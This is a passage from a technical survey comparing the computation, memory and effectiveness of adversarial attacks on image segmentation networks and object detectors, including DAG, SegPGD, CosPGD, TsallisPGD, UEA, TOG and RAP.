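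DAG needs more iterations on adversarially trained networks. On VOC, the conversion gives about 125 iterations for the adversarially trained DeepLabV3, against 37 to 72 for the three undefended networks. Fooling a more resistant network takes a larger perturbation, which DAG can only build up in small steps. DAG therefore takes more computation on the networks whose robustness researchers most want to measure.

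Chow and colleagues measured 7.99 seconds per image for DAG, including the final detection, on a Faster R-CNN detector that processes a clean image in 0.14 seconds. Wei and colleagues measured 9.3 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues, however, report that DAG was one of four attacks that took from one minute to more than ten per image in a test by Xu, Zhu and Wang. The reported count of 50 to 100 queries is close to what others found, so most of the difference must come from the hardware or the code. Iteration counts are therefore better than seconds for comparing studies.

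### Memory

Each iteration also needs enough GPU memory to store the network's layer outputs from the forward pass until the backward pass is done, because backpropagation reuses them to compute the gradient. Rony and colleagues needed about 22 GiB to compute one gradient of the HRNet-based FCN on a 2048×1024 Cityscapes image.

The logits for 2.1 million pixels and 19 classes fill about 0.16 GB at four bytes per number, less than 1% of the total. Nearly all the rest is the output of earlier layers, which segmentation networks compute for large images and often at high resolution.

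A 500-iteration attack needs about as much memory as a single step, because the GPU can discard the stored outputs after each update to the image. Memory limits which networks a researcher can attack. Rony and colleagues left out DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 on Cityscapes, as well as the largest SegFormers, because a single gradient needed more than 40 GB.

### Why the shrinking active set saves little

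The shrinking active set does not make DAG's iterations much faster, despite what Xie and colleagues say. In segmentation, the backward pass still runs through all the shared layers. The gradient it starts from is zero at the dropped pixels, but a GPU normally takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number.

Neither the published algorithm nor the version that Rony and colleagues describe crops the image to the area around the last active pixels and runs only that part through the network. Cropping would not help much on VOC, because one pixel's scores in the VGG-based FCN depend on a window of about 404×404 pixels, which covers the full height of a 500×375 image and most of its width. On Cityscapes, the same window covers about 8% of the image, so cropping could make the last iterations faster if the remaining pixels were close together. However, each iteration also has to check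 whether dropped pixels elsewhere have become correct again, and that requires a forward pass over the whole image.

DAG can save a little more computation on detectors. The backbone processes the full image once per iteration, however many boxes are active. The second stage handles each box separately, but DAG rebuilds its active set from the full list at every iteration, so it has to classify the dropped boxes too. Only the backward pass through the second stage takes less computation as the set shrinks.

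### Slow for some uses, cheap for others

DAG is far too slow to attack live video. Nguyen and colleagues put the minimum rate for detecting fast objects, as in traffic monitoring, at 10 frames per second. A one-minute clip at that rate has 600 frames, so at 8 seconds per frame DAG would need 80 minutes. Slow-moving scenes, such as people walking through an area, need only 2 or 3 frames per second, but the attack would still take 16 to 24 minutes for every minute of video.

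Adversarial training is just as impractical, because it needs new perturbations for every batch of images. DAG takes 19.5 seconds per image on DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-50, so generating perturbations for the 2,975 Cityscapes training images would take 16 hours per pass, and training requires many passes. Training on smaller crops would reduce this time. Gu and colleagues estimate that ordinary adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as normal training, and the attacks they used for it had only three or seven iterations.

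DAG is one of the faster attacks for testing a finished network. With the longer step, it takes just under 7 hours to perturb the 500 Cityscapes validation images against SegFormer MiT-B3, while the 500-iteration attack takes more than 24 hours. DAG averaged 62 backward passes per image, compared with 260 to 520 for the other attacks that Rony and colleagues tested.

That gap is partly due to a difference in purpose. DAG was the only attack in the comparison that stopped as soon as it succeeded, while the others used all their iterations to look for a smaller perturbation. The PGD versions, for example, repeated a 40-iteration attack 13 times with different limits to find the smallest one that worked. A single 40-iteration run of PGD at a fixed limit takes less computation than the average DAG attack.

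## Faster segmentation attacks that reweight the pixels

PGD ruins the output of an undefended segmentation network within a few iterations, but it makes slow progress against adversarially trained networks. Gu and colleagues found that PGD with a limit of 8/255 reduced the mIoU of one such network, a PSPNet trained on PASCAL VOC, to 20.0% after 10 iterations, 15.8% after 40 and 13.9% after 100. Since 2022, several groups have traced this slowness to the loss. Their attacks keep PGD's limit and sign steps but change how much each pixel counts in the gradient. This adds almost no computation, because each iteration still takes one forward and one backward pass.

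### Where PGD's gradient goes

PGD raises the cross-entropy averaged over all pixels. A pixel's cross-entropy has no upper bound, so it keeps growing after the network has mislabelled the pixel. If the probability of the true class at such a pixel falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the pixel's loss rises by 4.6, but the attacker gains nothing. Lowering that probability from 0.9 to 0.4 at a correctly labelled pixel would create a new error, but it raises the loss by only 0.8.

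Gu and colleagues tracked the share of pixels that the network mislabelled during an attack and how much of the loss came from those pixels. Under PGD, the mislabelled pixels soon supplied most of the loss, so the loss could keep rising while the share of mislabelled pixels barely changed.

A slow attack also makes networks look more robust than they are. According to *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026), early attacks that averaged the cross-entropy led researchers to believe that segmentation networks were more robust to perturbations than image classifiers.

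### SegPGD: a weight that changes over time

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2022, splits the pixels into the set $P^T$, which the network currently labels correctly, and the set $P^F$, which it mislabels. Each set gets its own weight:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j\in P^T} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k\in P^F} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

Here $HW$ is the number of pixels, $L_j$ is the cross-entropy at pixel $j$, $t$ is the current iteration and $T$ is the total number of iterations. Over ten iterations, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. The attack ignores the mislabelled pixels at first and weights correct and mislabelled pixels almost equally by the end, to keep the mislabelled ones from becoming correct again. Gu and colleagues also tried logarithmic and exponential schedules, which worked about as well.

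SegPGD's weights only partly correct the imbalance. In the earlier example of 9,000 nearly certain correct pixels and 1,000 badly wrong ones, the combined weights under plain cross-entropy are 90 and 990. Under SegPGD they start at 90 and 0, but the wrong pixels outweigh the correct ones once $\lambda$ passes 0.083. In a run of 100 iterations, that happens at the 18th if the probabilities don't change. SegPGD also doesn't change the relative weights within each set, so a correct pixel with a probability of 0.6 still counts 40 times as much as one with 0.99.

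Even so, 100 iterations of SegPGD left four adversarially trained PSPNets for PASCAL VOC with an mIoU 0.8 to 4.2 points lower than 100 iterations of PGD did. The largest difference was between 9.7% with SegPGD and 13.9% with PGD. SegPGD was also stronger when Gu and colleagues computed perturbations on an adversarially trained PSPNet and used them against an adversarially trained DeepLabV3, where the mIoU was 12.4% with SegPGD and 16.0% with PGD.

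With one iteration, $\lambda$ is 0, so the attack uses only the correctly classified pixels. This single-step version lowered the mIoU of an undefended PSPNet on PASCAL VOC to 30.8%, compared with 36.8% for the fast gradient sign method. Ignoring the misclassified pixels therefore helps at the start of an attack, before many of them become correctly classified again.

### DAG as the case λ = 0

Gu and colleagues describe DAG as a special case of SegPGD with $\lambda$ fixed at 0, "along with other minor differences". They attribute this setting's weakness to relapses, and they tested it in two ways.

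In the ablation, Gu and colleagues ran SegPGD with $\lambda$ fixed at 0, with constant values such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and with the rising schedule, which lowered the mIoU the most. They also compared SegPGD with their PGD-based version of DAG on an adversarially trained PSPNet and DeepLabV3, using PASCAL VOC. With the same number of passes through the network, SegPGD did more damage and converged faster. The paper plots both results as curves and doesn't give figures for the size of the gap.

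The differences between DAG and the rebuilt version are not minor, however. By Gu and colleagues' description, the rebuilt attack uses cross-entropy, and it shares little with the 2017 algorithm beyond the choice of pixels:

| | DAG (2017) | SegPGD with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at a pixel | true logit minus the adversarial label's logit | cross-entropy |
| Near-certain pixels | full weight | almost no weight |
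| Step | at most 0.5 gray levels, in proportion to the gradient | 2.55 gray levels for every value |
| Limit on the perturbation | none | 8/255 |
| End of the attack | when nearly all pixels are wrong | after a set number of iterations |

The last two rows reflect different goals. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) points out that SegPGD sets no requirement for how much of the prediction to destroy, whereas DAG aims to make every pixel wrong. A comparison at a fixed limit therefore suits SegPGD better than DAG, because SegPGD does as much damage as it can within that limit.

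The choice of loss also affects relapses. Among correctly classified pixels, cross-entropy gives the most weight to those close to the decision boundary. An attack with $\lambda=0$ pushes these pixels just across the boundary and drops them from the loss, and its next full-sized sign step can push them back.

### CosPGD: a separate weight for each pixel

In SegPGD, a pixel's weight jumps from $1-\lambda$ to $\lambda$ when its label changes. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *CosPGD*, replaced the jump with a weight that varies smoothly. They multiply the cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the network's output at the pixel and the ideal output, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

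$$L_{\text{CosPGD}} = \frac{s_y}{\lVert s\rVert_2}\cdot(-\log p_y)$$

The vector $s$ contains the logits mapped to values between 0 and 1, and $s_y$ is its entry for the true class. The weight is close to 1 when the network confidently predicts the true class and close to 0 when it confidently predicts another class.

How well this works depends on the function applied to the logits. With softmax, each class's output depends on all the logits, while the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps each logit separately. Suppose a pixel has logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "sofa". The network is right if the pixel belongs to a cat and badly wrong if it belongs to a sofa. The cosine weights for these two cases are 0.99 and 0.02 with softmax, but 0.64 and 0.47 with the sigmoid, which hardly separates them.

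Cross-entropy also weights the pixels, by 0.13 for the cat pixel and 0.98 for the sofa pixel. After multiplying the two weights, the sigmoid version still gives the misclassified pixel more than five times the influence of the correctly classified one, while the softmax version gives it about one seventh of the correct pixel's influence.

CosPGD also works on pixel-wise tasks other than segmentation, such as optical flow estimation, which predicts how far each pixel moves between two video frames. The robustness benchmark *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) treats CosPGD as the leading attack across pixel-wise tasks and notes that SegPGD applies only to semantic segmentation.

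### The Jensen–Shannon and masked losses

Croce and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The loss at a pixel is the divergence between the network's probabilities $p$ and the ideal output $e_y$:

$$L_{JS} = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(e_y\,\|\,m), \qquad m=\tfrac12(p+e_y)$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. The gradient that Croce and colleagues derive can be rewritten as the cross-entropy gradient times one factor:

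$$\nabla_u L_{JS} = \tfrac12\, p_y \ln\!\Big(\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}\Big)\,\nabla_u L_{CE}$$

Here $u$ is the pixel's logits. The factor is 0.35 when the true-class probability $p_y$ is 0.99, 0.27 when it is 0.5 and 0.02 when it is 0.01, and it approaches zero as $p_y$ does. The loss therefore gives little weight to confidently wrong pixels without a mask or a schedule, while still giving some weight to pixels that have only just become wrong.

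Their second loss, masked cross-entropy, is harsher. It multiplies the cross-entropy by 1 while the network labels the pixel correctly and by 0 otherwise:

$$L_{MCE} = \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_c u_c = y\big]\cdot(-\log p_y)$$

This is the same selection as DAG's active set and SegPGD with $\lambda = 0$. Croce and colleagues note that Xie and colleagues had used this kind of mask with a margin loss, and acknowledge that ignored pixels can become correctly classified again and make the attack oscillate.

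Masking creates a further problem for Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. Auto-PGD shortens its steps when the loss stops improving. But the mask removes a pixel's loss from the total once the attack flips that pixel. For instance, a pixel with a true-class probability just above 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss before it flips and nothing afterward. Auto-PGD could therefore shorten its steps because the attack is succeeding. Croce and colleagues avoid this by applying the mask only when they compute the gradient, so that Auto-PGD monitors the unmasked loss.

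They also made a version of the masked loss aimed at mIoU. Because mIoU depends on the whole test set, an attacker cannot optimize it one image at a time. However, dropping the falsely added pixels from the denominator of IoU can only raise it:

$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} \le \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

The right-hand side is the share of a class's true pixels that the network classifies correctly, and it is a sum over images. Croce and colleagues therefore divide each pixel's masked loss by the number of pixels its class has in the training set. If road pixels are 100 times as common as pedestrian pixels, each pedestrian pixel counts 100 times as much as a road pixel. On an adversarially trained UPerNet for PASCAL VOC, with perturbations limited to 12/255, the ordinary masked loss reduced pixel accuracy to 31.5% and mIoU to 10.3%. The class-balanced version reduced mIoU further, to 6.7%, but left pixel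 accuracy higher, at 36.9%.

Croce and colleagues compared single attacks at 300 iterations in 18 settings, covering six networks with three limits each. The masked loss produced the lowest pixel accuracy in 11 settings, and the Jensen–Shannon loss did so in the other 7.

### TsallisPGD: moving the focus during the attack

Matyasko and colleagues use a family of losses, the Tsallis cross-entropy, with one adjustable parameter $q$:

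$$L_q = \frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}, \qquad \nabla L_q = p_y^{\,1-q}\,\nabla L_{CE}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at $q=0$ it is $1-p_y$. The loss is bounded for any $q$ below 1, and the factor $p_y^{1-q}$ shrinks the gradient of pixels whose true class already has a low probability. With $q=-2$, the factor is 0.73 when the true class has probability 0.9 and 0.001 when it has probability 0.1.

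The parameter also determines which pixels receive the most weight. Using a lower bound on the size of the gradient, Matyasko and colleagues show that its peak lies at

$$p_y^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

This is 0.75 for $q=-2$, 0.5 for $q=0$ and 0 for $q=1$. The best fixed value of $q$ depended on the network, the limit and the metric. On an adversarially trained PSPNet for Cityscapes with a limit of 0.25/255, $q=-2$ gave the lowest accuracy and $q=0$ the lowest mIoU. On the UPerNet for PASCAL VOC at 12/255, the best fixed value reduced accuracy to 31.5%, compared with 52.4% for $q=1$. Combining the runs with different fixed values reduced it to 27.2%, which suggests that the runs fool different pixels.

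TsallisPGD therefore raises $q$ during the attack. Matyasko and colleagues tried six linear schedules on held-out images, chose the one from −2 to 1, and used it for every network. Like SegPGD, TsallisPGD starts with the correctly classified pixels and ends with plain cross-entropy, but it also changes how those pixels are weighted relative to one another.

All these attacks weight the cross-entropy gradient, so we can compare them in one table. The table assumes that the true class and one wrong class share all the probability, so a pixel is classified correctly when its true class has a probability above 0.5. Each row shows how much a pixel counts relative to one with a probability of 0.9 on its true class.

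| Attack | 0.99 (right) | 0.9 (right) | 0.6 (right) | 0.1 (wrong) | 0.01 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 9.9 |
| SegPGD, halfway (λ = 0.25) | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| CosPGD, softmax | 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| TsallisPGD, start (q = −2) | 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0 |
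| DAG | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The newer attacks differ mainly in the two right-hand columns. They all give little weight to a pixel that the network labels with near certainty, about a tenth of what they give a pixel at 0.9 confidence. DAG's logit difference weights both pixels equally.

### Six losses at 300 iterations

Matyasko and colleagues compared TsallisPGD with five other attacks on seven networks, four PSPNets and three more recent designs. The networks covered PASCAL VOC, Cityscapes and ADE20K, a benchmark with about 150 classes. They tested each network at three limits, which gave 21 settings, and ranked the attacks in each setting from 1 (most damaging) to 6.

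| Attack | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 |

TsallisPGD and the masked loss were within 2 points of accuracy of each other in every setting, while plain PGD was up to 22 points behind TsallisPGD. Most of the gain therefore comes from replacing the plain average, and the choice among the better replacements matters much less.

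The comparison isolates the effect of the loss better than earlier ones did, because every attack used Auto-PGD with 300 iterations, one random start and a scheme from Croce and colleagues that gradually tightens the perturbation limit. The first 90 iterations allow twice the final limit, the next 90 allow 1.5 times, and the last 120 use the limit itself. They introduced the scheme because attacks sometimes got stuck at the final limit, and found that it beat both a constant limit and several restarts in almost every case.

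In their own 2024 comparison, however, they gave Auto-PGD and the tightening limit only to their own losses, and ran SegPGD and CosPGD with fixed steps. The two papers share three adversarially trained networks, which shows how much this mattered. The figures are pixel accuracy in percent after attacks with a limit of 12/255:

| Network | SegPGD, 2024 | SegPGD, 2026 | CosPGD, 2024 | CosPGD, 2026 | Masked, 2024 | Masked, 2026 |
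|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, VOC | 45.3 | 35.9 | 56.6 | 34.6 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 5.5 | 5.3 | 19.5 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 17.4 | 10.4 | 25.6 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 9.8 |

The masked loss had the same kind of optimizer in both papers, and its results hardly changed. SegPGD improved by 9.4 points on the first network and 7.0 on the third, so much of the masked loss's lead there in 2024 came from the optimizer. CosPGD improved even more and overtook SegPGD on all three networks. Part of that may come from the choice of function. Croce and colleagues used the sigmoid, whereas Matyasko and colleagues seem to have used the softmax, since they plot CosPGD's weight against the softmax probability.

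### Why masking beats SegPGD here

In the 2022 experiments, attacking only the correct pixels did worse than SegPGD. In the 2026 comparison, the masked loss, which also attacks only the correct pixels, lowered accuracy more than SegPGD did in 15 of 21 settings. Both studies used cross-entropy, so the loss at each correct pixel cannot explain why their results differ.

One candidate is the size of the limit. Croce and colleagues conjecture that masking works best when the limit is large enough to fool most pixels, because the wrong ones then lie far from the boundary and seldom return. With a small limit, many wrong pixels stay near the boundary, and the attack has to keep them in the sum. The three networks above fit this conjecture. Each cell gives the accuracy left by SegPGD and then by the masked loss:

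| Network | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, VOC | 88.7 / 89.2 | 73.0 / 73.8 | 35.9 / 31.5 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 55.9 / 57.0 | 28.4 / 28.5 | 5.3 / 3.4 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 55.5 / 56.8 | 34.3 / 36.0 | 10.4 / 9.8 |

SegPGD was slightly better at the two smaller limits and the masked loss at the largest. On the four PSPNets, the masked loss was better at every limit. For example, on the adversarially trained PSPNet for Cityscapes, it left 2.7% at 1/255, compared with 12.4% for SegPGD.

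The limit alone cannot explain the disagreement between the two papers, though. Gu and colleagues attacked PSPNets with a limit of 8/255, which was enough to bring the mIoU of most of them below 20% within 100 iterations. According to the conjecture, masking should have done well there.

The step size is the likelier explanation. Gu and colleagues used fixed steps of 0.01, a third of their limit of 0.03, and ran at most 100 iterations. Because the steps never shrink, a late step can move a dropped pixel back across the boundary as easily as an early step moved it over. Auto-PGD shortens its steps as progress stalls, so it disturbs the dropped pixels less, and 300 iterations leave more time to fool any that return. Starting with twice the limit may also push pixels further from the boundary before the limit tightens. Running the masked loss with both kinds of step on the same networks would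 test this.

The 2026 result removes one reason to regard DAG's active set as a flaw, but it doesn't show how DAG itself would rank. DAG never shortens its steps, which should make relapses more likely. However, each step changes a pixel value by at most a fifth as much as a step in the attack by Gu and colleagues, and changes most values by much less.

### Fewer iterations or more damage

A better loss can produce more damage in the same number of iterations, but it makes an attack faster only if it produces the same damage in fewer.

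Gu and colleagues show that SegPGD leaves a lower mIoU than PGD after 100 iterations, and that in shorter attacks it reaches a given mIoU in fewer iterations. The comparisons by Croce and colleagues and by Matyasko and colleagues measure damage after 300 iterations. TsallisPGD is the strongest of the six attacks there, but one of the others could still be stronger after 10 iterations.

The schedules also make it harder to stop early in the way DAG does. SegPGD sets $\lambda$ from the planned number of iterations, so the first 50 iterations of a 100-iteration run differ from a complete 50-iteration run. At the 50th iteration, $\lambda$ is 0.245 in the longer run and 0.49 in the shorter one. TsallisPGD's sweep of $q$ also depends on the planned number of iterations. An attacker who wants the shortest successful run has to guess its length or try several lengths. CosPGD's weights depend only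 on the current output, so with fixed steps the attacker can stop as soon as enough pixels are wrong. The tightening limit makes early stopping harder whichever loss is used, because the perturbation may exceed the final limit for the first 180 of 300 iterations.

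## Faster attacks on object detectors: trained generators and short step budgets

The reweighted segmentation losses make each iteration more damaging, but every iteration still requires a forward and a backward pass. Researchers who attack detectors have reduced the computation in two other ways. Some train a network in advance to produce perturbations, so that each attack takes a single forward pass. Others use a fixed number of iterations, about ten, and take larger steps than DAG does.

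### UEA: DAG's loss inside a generator

Wei and colleagues wanted to attack video, where DAG would need a separate run for every frame. Their attack, Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), trains a generator, a network that takes a photograph and outputs a perturbed version of it. During training, the weights of the detector under attack, a Faster R-CNN with a VGG backbone, stay fixed, and only the generator changes. The generator minimizes a sum of four parts:

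$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + 0.05\,L_2 + L_{\text{DAG}} + \sum_{m} w_m \,\lVert A_m \circ (X_m - R_m)\rVert_2$$

The first part comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which the generator trains against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell clean photographs from perturbed ones, and the generator's loss falls when the discriminator gets it wrong. The second part is the Euclidean distance between the clean and perturbed images. Both parts keep the perturbation faint, but neither sets a hard limit on it as PGD's projection does.

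The third part is DAG's loss, summed over all proposals with a score of at least 0.7. UEA has no active set, so a proposal that the detector already misclassifies still contributes to the loss.

The last part attacks the backbone. Here $X_m$ is the feature map at layer $m$, $R_m$ is a random map fixed throughout training, and $\circ$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. Minimizing the distance pulls the features toward this noise. Wei and colleagues apply this to two middle layers of VGG, with weights $w_m$ of 0.0001 and 0.0002.

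The map $A_m$ concentrates this effect on objects. Each pixel's weight is the sum of the scores of the proposals that cover it, divided by the total number of proposals, 300. A dog pixel covered by 60 proposals with an average score of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.18, while a sky pixel covered by three proposals with scores of 0.2 gets 0.002.

Wei and colleagues added the feature loss so that the attack would transfer. SSD300, a one-stage detector for 300×300 images, has no proposals, but theirs used the same VGG design as a backbone. They tested both attacks on PASCAL VOC 2007, computing the perturbations on Faster R-CNN alone:

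| | Clean images | After DAG | After UEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP of Faster R-CNN | 70% | 5% | 5% |
| mAP of SSD300 | 68% | 64% | 20% |
| Seconds to perturb one image | | 9.3 | 0.01 |

DAG and UEA were equally effective against Faster R-CNN, the network they were made for, but only UEA had much effect on SSD300. When Wei and colleagues removed the feature loss and kept DAG's loss, the generator still fooled Faster R-CNN but had a limited effect on SSD300.

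On video, UEA cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN from 0.43 to 0.03 and that of an SSD300 from 0.50 to 0.06. It took 0.3 seconds per frame, thirty times as long as it took per photograph, so a ten-second clip at 25 frames per second would take 75 seconds to perturb.

### What "1000 times faster" leaves out

Wei and colleagues describe UEA as almost 1000 times faster than DAG (0.01 seconds against 9.3). That comparison excludes the time spent training UEA's generator. They trained it on the 5,011 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and got the best weights after six epochs, or about 30,000 single-image passes. Each pass runs forward and backward through the detector, like a DAG iteration, and also through the generator.

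We can estimate from this how many images an attacker has to perturb before UEA saves time. If DAG took about 41 iterations per image, as it did on a similar detector in 2017, each iteration lasted about 0.23 seconds. At that speed, UEA's 30,000 training passes take just under two hours, and UEA saves time after roughly 700 images. However, Cilloni, Walter and Fleming (2022), in *Focused Adversarial Attacks*, say that training takes several days. If it takes three days, UEA saves time only after about 28,000 images, more than five times the size of the VOC test set, which DAG can attack in 13 hours.

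A generator also needs new training for a white-box attack on each new detector, because its losses depend on that detector's logits and features, whereas DAG can start on any two-stage detector immediately. A generator is therefore most useful for attacking one known detector on a long stream of images, and may offer no advantage to a researcher comparing ten detectors on a few thousand images.

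Attacks that use a trained generator still need iterations, but during training instead of during the attack. Bose and Aarabi trained a generator against a face detector and found it crucial to spend several iterations on each training image, "like DAG". Doing so also let the generator fool the detector with smaller perturbations.

According to Cilloni and colleagues, a later version of UEA runs the generator repeatedly, checks the result with an object detector and stops once the image fools it. They report that it takes 1.8 seconds, compared with 8.4 seconds for UEA. The 8.4 seconds is hard to reconcile with the 0.01 seconds that Wei and colleagues measured for a single forward pass, and may be the time for a generator that also runs many times per image.

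A generator can also produce one perturbation for all images. As *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains, the attacker feeds it a fixed pattern of noise instead of the photograph. The result is a universal perturbation, like those that Metzen and colleagues computed for segmentation, and the attacker then only has to add it to each image.

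### TOG: ten steps on the detector's own loss

A short attack needs a loss that applies to any detector. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, took the one that developers already use to train the detector, the sum of its objectness, box and class losses. The untargeted version of TOG (short for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient") raises this loss by changing the image:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\big(L_{\text{obj}} + L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{class}}\big)\Big)$$

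This is PGD with a detector's loss. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.008 (about two gray levels), the perturbation limit is 0.031 (about eight gray levels), and the attack takes ten iterations.

TOG works on one-stage detectors because they also have a training loss, although they lack the proposal stage that DAG manipulates to build its list of targets. In a two-stage detector, the loss also covers the proposal stage. Each forward pass computes this loss on the current image's proposals, so TOG does not depend on a list of boxes that goes out of date.

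Changing the labels in the loss changes the kind of error:

- To make objects vanish, the attacker lowers the objectness loss for an image that supposedly contains no objects.
- To create false objects, the attacker raises that same loss.
- To relabel objects, the attacker replaces their classes with chosen wrong ones and lowers the full training loss.

The relabelling version comes closest to DAG's goal. When Chow and colleagues chose the least likely class as the target for every object, fewer than 80% of objects received that label, but nearly all received some wrong label, which is almost complete success by DAG's criterion.

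In the same study, the untargeted version reduced every detector's mAP on PASCAL VOC to below 3%. It took 0.39 seconds per image on SSD300, whose mAP fell from 76.11% to 0.86%, and 0.98 seconds on a YOLOv3, whose mAP fell from 83.43% to 0.56%.

Chow and colleagues also made a universal version, which adds the same perturbation to every image to make objects vanish from the detector's output. For a small YOLOv3, computing this perturbation from 12,800 training images took eight hours. Adding it to a new image took 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds to compute the vanishing attack separately for each image. The universal version therefore saves time after about 78,000 images.

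The universal perturbation also does less damage than the image-specific attack, because it has to work on every image and cannot use the details of any particular one. The small YOLOv3 had an mAP of 20.44% under the universal perturbation and 0.58% under the image-specific attack. A larger SSD, for 512×512 images, had 46.17% and 9.90%, respectively.

### RAP: attacking the proposal stage

RAP, the attack in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, disrupts only the first stage of a two-stage detector. For each proposal that matches an object, it lowers the logarithm of the objectness score and pulls the predicted corrections to the box's position and size toward a very large value, 100,000. The second stage classifies the boxes proposed by the first, so it can't classify objects correctly if none of those boxes are usable.

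RAP stops when no matching proposal is left, when the image quality falls below a set level, or after 210 iterations. In the original experiments on COCO, every run reached 210 iterations. The attack reduced the mAP of a VGG-based Faster R-CNN, at an IoU of 0.5, from 59.2% to 5.1%. So an attack can sharply reduce a two-stage detector's accuracy without DAG's class loss, but it may take more iterations than DAG if it lacks a good stopping rule.

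Attacking the proposal network was also meant to help transfer, because many detectors contain a similar one. The effect was modest. Half the sum of the perturbations from five different proposal networks reduced the mAP of R-FCN, an unseen detector, from 60.1% to 47.0%.

### Four attacks on the same detector

Chow and colleagues ran DAG, RAP, UEA and TOG against the same Faster R-CNN on the PASCAL VOC test images. The times include the final detection. Structural similarity (SSIM) measures how alike two images look and is 1 for identical images.

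| Attack | mAP, % | Seconds per image | Largest change, gray levels | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.37 | 0.14 | 0 | 1 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.99 | 6.1 | 0.999 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 4.04 | 20.9 | 0.994 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 0.17 | 87.5 | 0.652 |
| TOG | 2.64 | 1.68 | 7.9 | 0.862 |

TOG did slightly more damage than DAG in about a fifth of the time, mostly because it ran fewer iterations. It ran ten, at about 0.15 seconds each. If DAG averaged about 41 iterations here too, each took about 0.19 seconds, only a quarter longer than TOG's.

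TOG changes the image more than DAG and RAP do, because its sign steps alter nearly every pixel. Chow and colleagues note that the extra iterations let DAG and RAP keep their perturbations much fainter. The comparison does not show how DAG would do with TOG's budget, or how small TOG's perturbation could be with DAG's number of iterations.

UEA was by far the fastest, adding 0.03 seconds to the detection time, but it did the least damage and changed the image most. It left the detector with an mAP of 18%, compared with the 5% that Wei and colleagues reported. Chow and colleagues attribute the difference to image size, because they had to enlarge the generator's 300×300 images for a detector that takes 600×600 ones.

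Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They resized the perturbed images and ran the detector at several resolutions. The table gives the mAP in percent:

| Attack | Computed at | 300×300 | 400×400 | 600×600 | 800×800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 65.33 | 67.85 | 67.37 | 67.76 |
| UEA | 300×300 | 3.86 | 11.88 | 18.07 | 17.34 |
| TOG | 600×600 | 50.15 | 29.50 | 2.64 | 3.86 |
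| RAP | 600×600 | 58.45 | 54.32 | 4.78 | 50.12 |
| DAG | 600×600 | 62.89 | 59.82 | 2.84 | 13.75 |

At its own resolution, UEA left an mAP of 3.86%, close to the original result. Resizing hurts the faint perturbations most. DAG's lost nearly all their effect when Chow and colleagues shrank the images to half their width, probably because shrinking averages or drops the fine detail. (DAG's score at 600×600 is 2.84% in this experiment and 3.56% in the other.)

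The size of UEA's perturbation is harder to explain. Wei and colleagues describe the changes to their images as always imperceptible, but a change of 87 gray levels and an SSIM of 0.652 both indicate differences that are easy to see. Enlarging an image also blurs it, which may account for part of the low SSIM. But UEA sets no hard limit on the perturbation, so large changes are possible.

UEA's large perturbations may also explain why it transfers better, as Chow and colleagues suggest. They tested perturbations from the Faster R-CNN on four one-stage detectors, and none lost more than three points of mAP to DAG. Under UEA, the two SSD detectors, which share the VGG backbone, lost 38% and 40% of their mAP. But a YOLOv3 with an unrelated backbone also lost 38%, and one with MobileNet lost 56%. If shared features were the main reason, the SSD detectors should have lost the most. The feature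 loss clearly helped against SSD300 in the original ablation, so features probably matter, but separating their effect from that of perturbation size would require a comparison at equal size.

### Ignoring the outputs that detect nothing

Dropping targets saves DAG little computation, and a similar idea for one-stage detectors also saves little. Cilloni and colleagues ran RetinaNet, a one-stage detector that produces about eight million class scores per image, on a photograph and found that 99.98% of the scores were at or below 0.05. Their attack therefore adds up only the scores above a threshold, such as 0.5, and takes sign steps that lower the sum.

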